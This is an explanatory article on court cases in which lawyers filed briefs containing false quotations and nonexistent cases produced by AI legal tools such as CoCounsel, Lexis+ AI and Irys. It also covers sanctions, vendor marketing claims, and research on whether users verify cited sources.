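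The judges grew suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, including one attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines. The briefs also misdescribed two earlier decisions. They said the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld it. The briefs also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although he had conceded that he had.

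Every authority in question was real, but the Sixth Circuit held that this did not excuse the lawyer. Links to the sources would have opened correctly without revealing the errors. Searching the sources for the exact words would have exposed all three false quotations in minutes, but catching the error about *Washington* required reading how the case ended.

The court's evidence about CoCounsel came from the lawyer, who admitted that AI had generated the quotations and other legal errors. The opinion describes no examination of the software, so it is unclear whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and misstated it or wrote about the case without retrieving it. The opinion also gives no reason to think that this brief was typical of CoCounsel's output.

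The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

### Cases where the tool's part is less clear

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case, two law firms represented the plaintiff. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to make an outline and sent it to the other, where colleagues put the material into a brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The lawyer later named CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini together, the ABA Journal reports, so the errors cannot be traced to any one of them.

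A special master, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, noticed two bad citations. An associate sent a corrected brief, but it still contained six hallucinations, according to Charlotin. The firms had to pay $31,100.

In 2026, State Farm's own lawyers were caught using false citations in a lawsuit by a homeowner in Carson, California, over repairs after a fire. The homeowner's lawyers could not find some of the cases cited. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that one of the insurer's lawyers confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and false quotations. That lawyer had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers, and wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and ran its own citation check. The lead lawyer told the court he had not known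 that she used AI.

In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa found that Irys's current documentation describes a case search that uses the free CourtListener collection and a separate feature for checking citations. The documentation doesn't establish what the lawyer saw or which features she used, but it shows how easily someone could assume that a search tool had also verified its results.

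The table compares what is known about each product. The last column matters because a lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to blame the software.

| Case | Products named | Errors | Evidence about the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | CoCounsel | Three false quotations, two misstated decisions | The lawyer's admission and the file name |
| *Lacey* | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision, Gemini | Two nonexistent cases, four false quotations | The lawyer's statement, which names all three together |
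| *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025) | Lexis+ AI | One nonexistent case, two misrepresented ones | The lawyer's statement |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Casetext and vLex, among others | False citations | The lawyer's statement; the court did not decide which source was at fault |
| State Farm's 2026 filings | Irys | Seven citations to nonexistent cases, plus false quotations | The lawyer's statement |

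These cases show that lawyers who use professional tools can make the same kinds of errors in their filings as people who use chatbots. Only *Farris* links particular errors to a large publisher's AI product with much confidence, and even there the court relied on the lawyer's account.

### What the vendors promised

The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* told the court that LexisNexis had marketed Lexis+ AI as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". As explained earlier, LexisNexis meant only that its linked citations were real. Charlotin does not record whether the nonexistent case had a link. The parties later agreed to dismiss the lawsuit.

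Other vendors have made similar promises while leaving the checking to lawyers. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) quotes an early claim that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answers from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but in the same article it told attorneys to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point.

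The company's newer marketing is more careful. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes CoCounsel Legal as built on the premise that lawyers should be able to verify everything it produces before they sign. This describes the product better, and it also puts responsibility for errors on the customer.

None of the vendors was a party to the five lawsuits, so those courts had no reason to decide whether a vendor owed anyone compensation. A law firm that wanted its money back would have to rely on its contract and any promises the vendor had made, and it would have the same duty to the court whether or not it recovered the money.

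### Who bears the cost

The law firm Kegler Brown says courts agree that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but disagree about how harshly to treat those who don't. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. The median financial penalty or fee award was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case where lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims that depended on them, which the court called a coverup.

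A lawyer's behavior after the error often affects the penalty. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay $2,500, and the Fifth Circuit wrote that her sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. State Farm's lawyer had to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount at which California law requires notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

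Penalties that small may be too weak to change habits, especially if most errors go unnoticed. They also rarely reflect the burden on other people. Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a document doesn't check it, opponents, law clerks and judges have to.

In 2025, a British Columbia tribunal decided a dispute in which a woman representing herself had cited four cases that do not exist, including one to support the opposite of what the law says. The owner of the opposing company, who apparently had no lawyer either, struggled to make sense of her submissions. The tribunal observed that a language model can produce long submissions quickly, while the other party needs far longer to work out which cases are real. It ordered her to pay 500 Canadian dollars for the owner's wasted time.

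### Do readers open the sources?

Court records can't show how often checking works, because a lawyer who catches an error removes it before filing. Experiments can help, but those described here measure it only indirectly.

In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students using either AI tool left some hallucinations in their finished assignments. Their checking missed those errors, but how many others they caught can't be determined from the counts.

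In medicine, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy in Feng and colleagues' study was wider when physicians could see its citations. This is consistent with citations raising trust without anyone opening them, but as noted earlier, it could also be chance.

Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which legal experts edited AI-written summaries. When the software highlighted the source text behind a summary, the experts trusted it more and spent less time editing. Editing time could have fallen because highlighting helped the experts check faster or because it persuaded them to check less. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to plant errors in the summaries and count how many the experts missed.

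Workplace habits also affect whether users check AI output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it either. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing hallucinated quotations, and a book about AI's effect on truth that contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

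### Does checking use up the time saved?

Axios also warns that double-checking AI output can take up the time the tool saved. Thomson Reuters argues that lawyers can check CoCounsel's answers quickly because the answers include citations. Both can be right, because some citations take much longer to check than others.

Suppose AI saves a lawyer five hours on a brief with 40 citations. Thirty are simple to check, such as exact quotations, and take five minutes each to find and confirm. The other ten describe what a court decided and take 15 minutes each, because the lawyer has to read much of the opinion. Checking all 40 takes five hours, which cancels the saving. If links to the right passage cut the simple checks to one minute each, the total falls to three hours and the lawyer still saves two. The ten harder citations take up 150 of those 180 minutes.

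These figures are invented, but a lawyer could measure the real ones in an afternoon. The comparison with ordinary research is also complicated, because a lawyer who finds a case by reading it does most of the checking along the way. Lawyers have always had to verify their citations, but with an AI draft they get the sentence first and have to do the reading separately.

A linked passage can also mislead. When Lexis+ AI described Missouri's ban on camping on state land as current law, it cited the opinion that struck the ban down. A link to the paragraph describing the ban would have appeared to confirm the answer. Readers would have to read past that paragraph to find the ruling, and they are less likely to do so when the link saves them time by showing only that paragraph.

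Users have more to check too, since newer models cite more cases per document. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. Lawyers who filed fake citations have already told courts that they lacked the time to check them.

Automated checkers can do some of this work, mostly the easy part. Even a simple search for a case's name needs some care, because judges often name the fake cases when they explain a penalty, and a hurried reader could mistake a mention in a genuine opinion for proof that the case exists. Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on such opinions, and Westlaw's appears within a day or two, according to the UNC Law Library.

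Links into a licensed database also help only its subscribers, and people who represent themselves usually don't subscribe. They are the largest group among the American entries in Charlotin's database.
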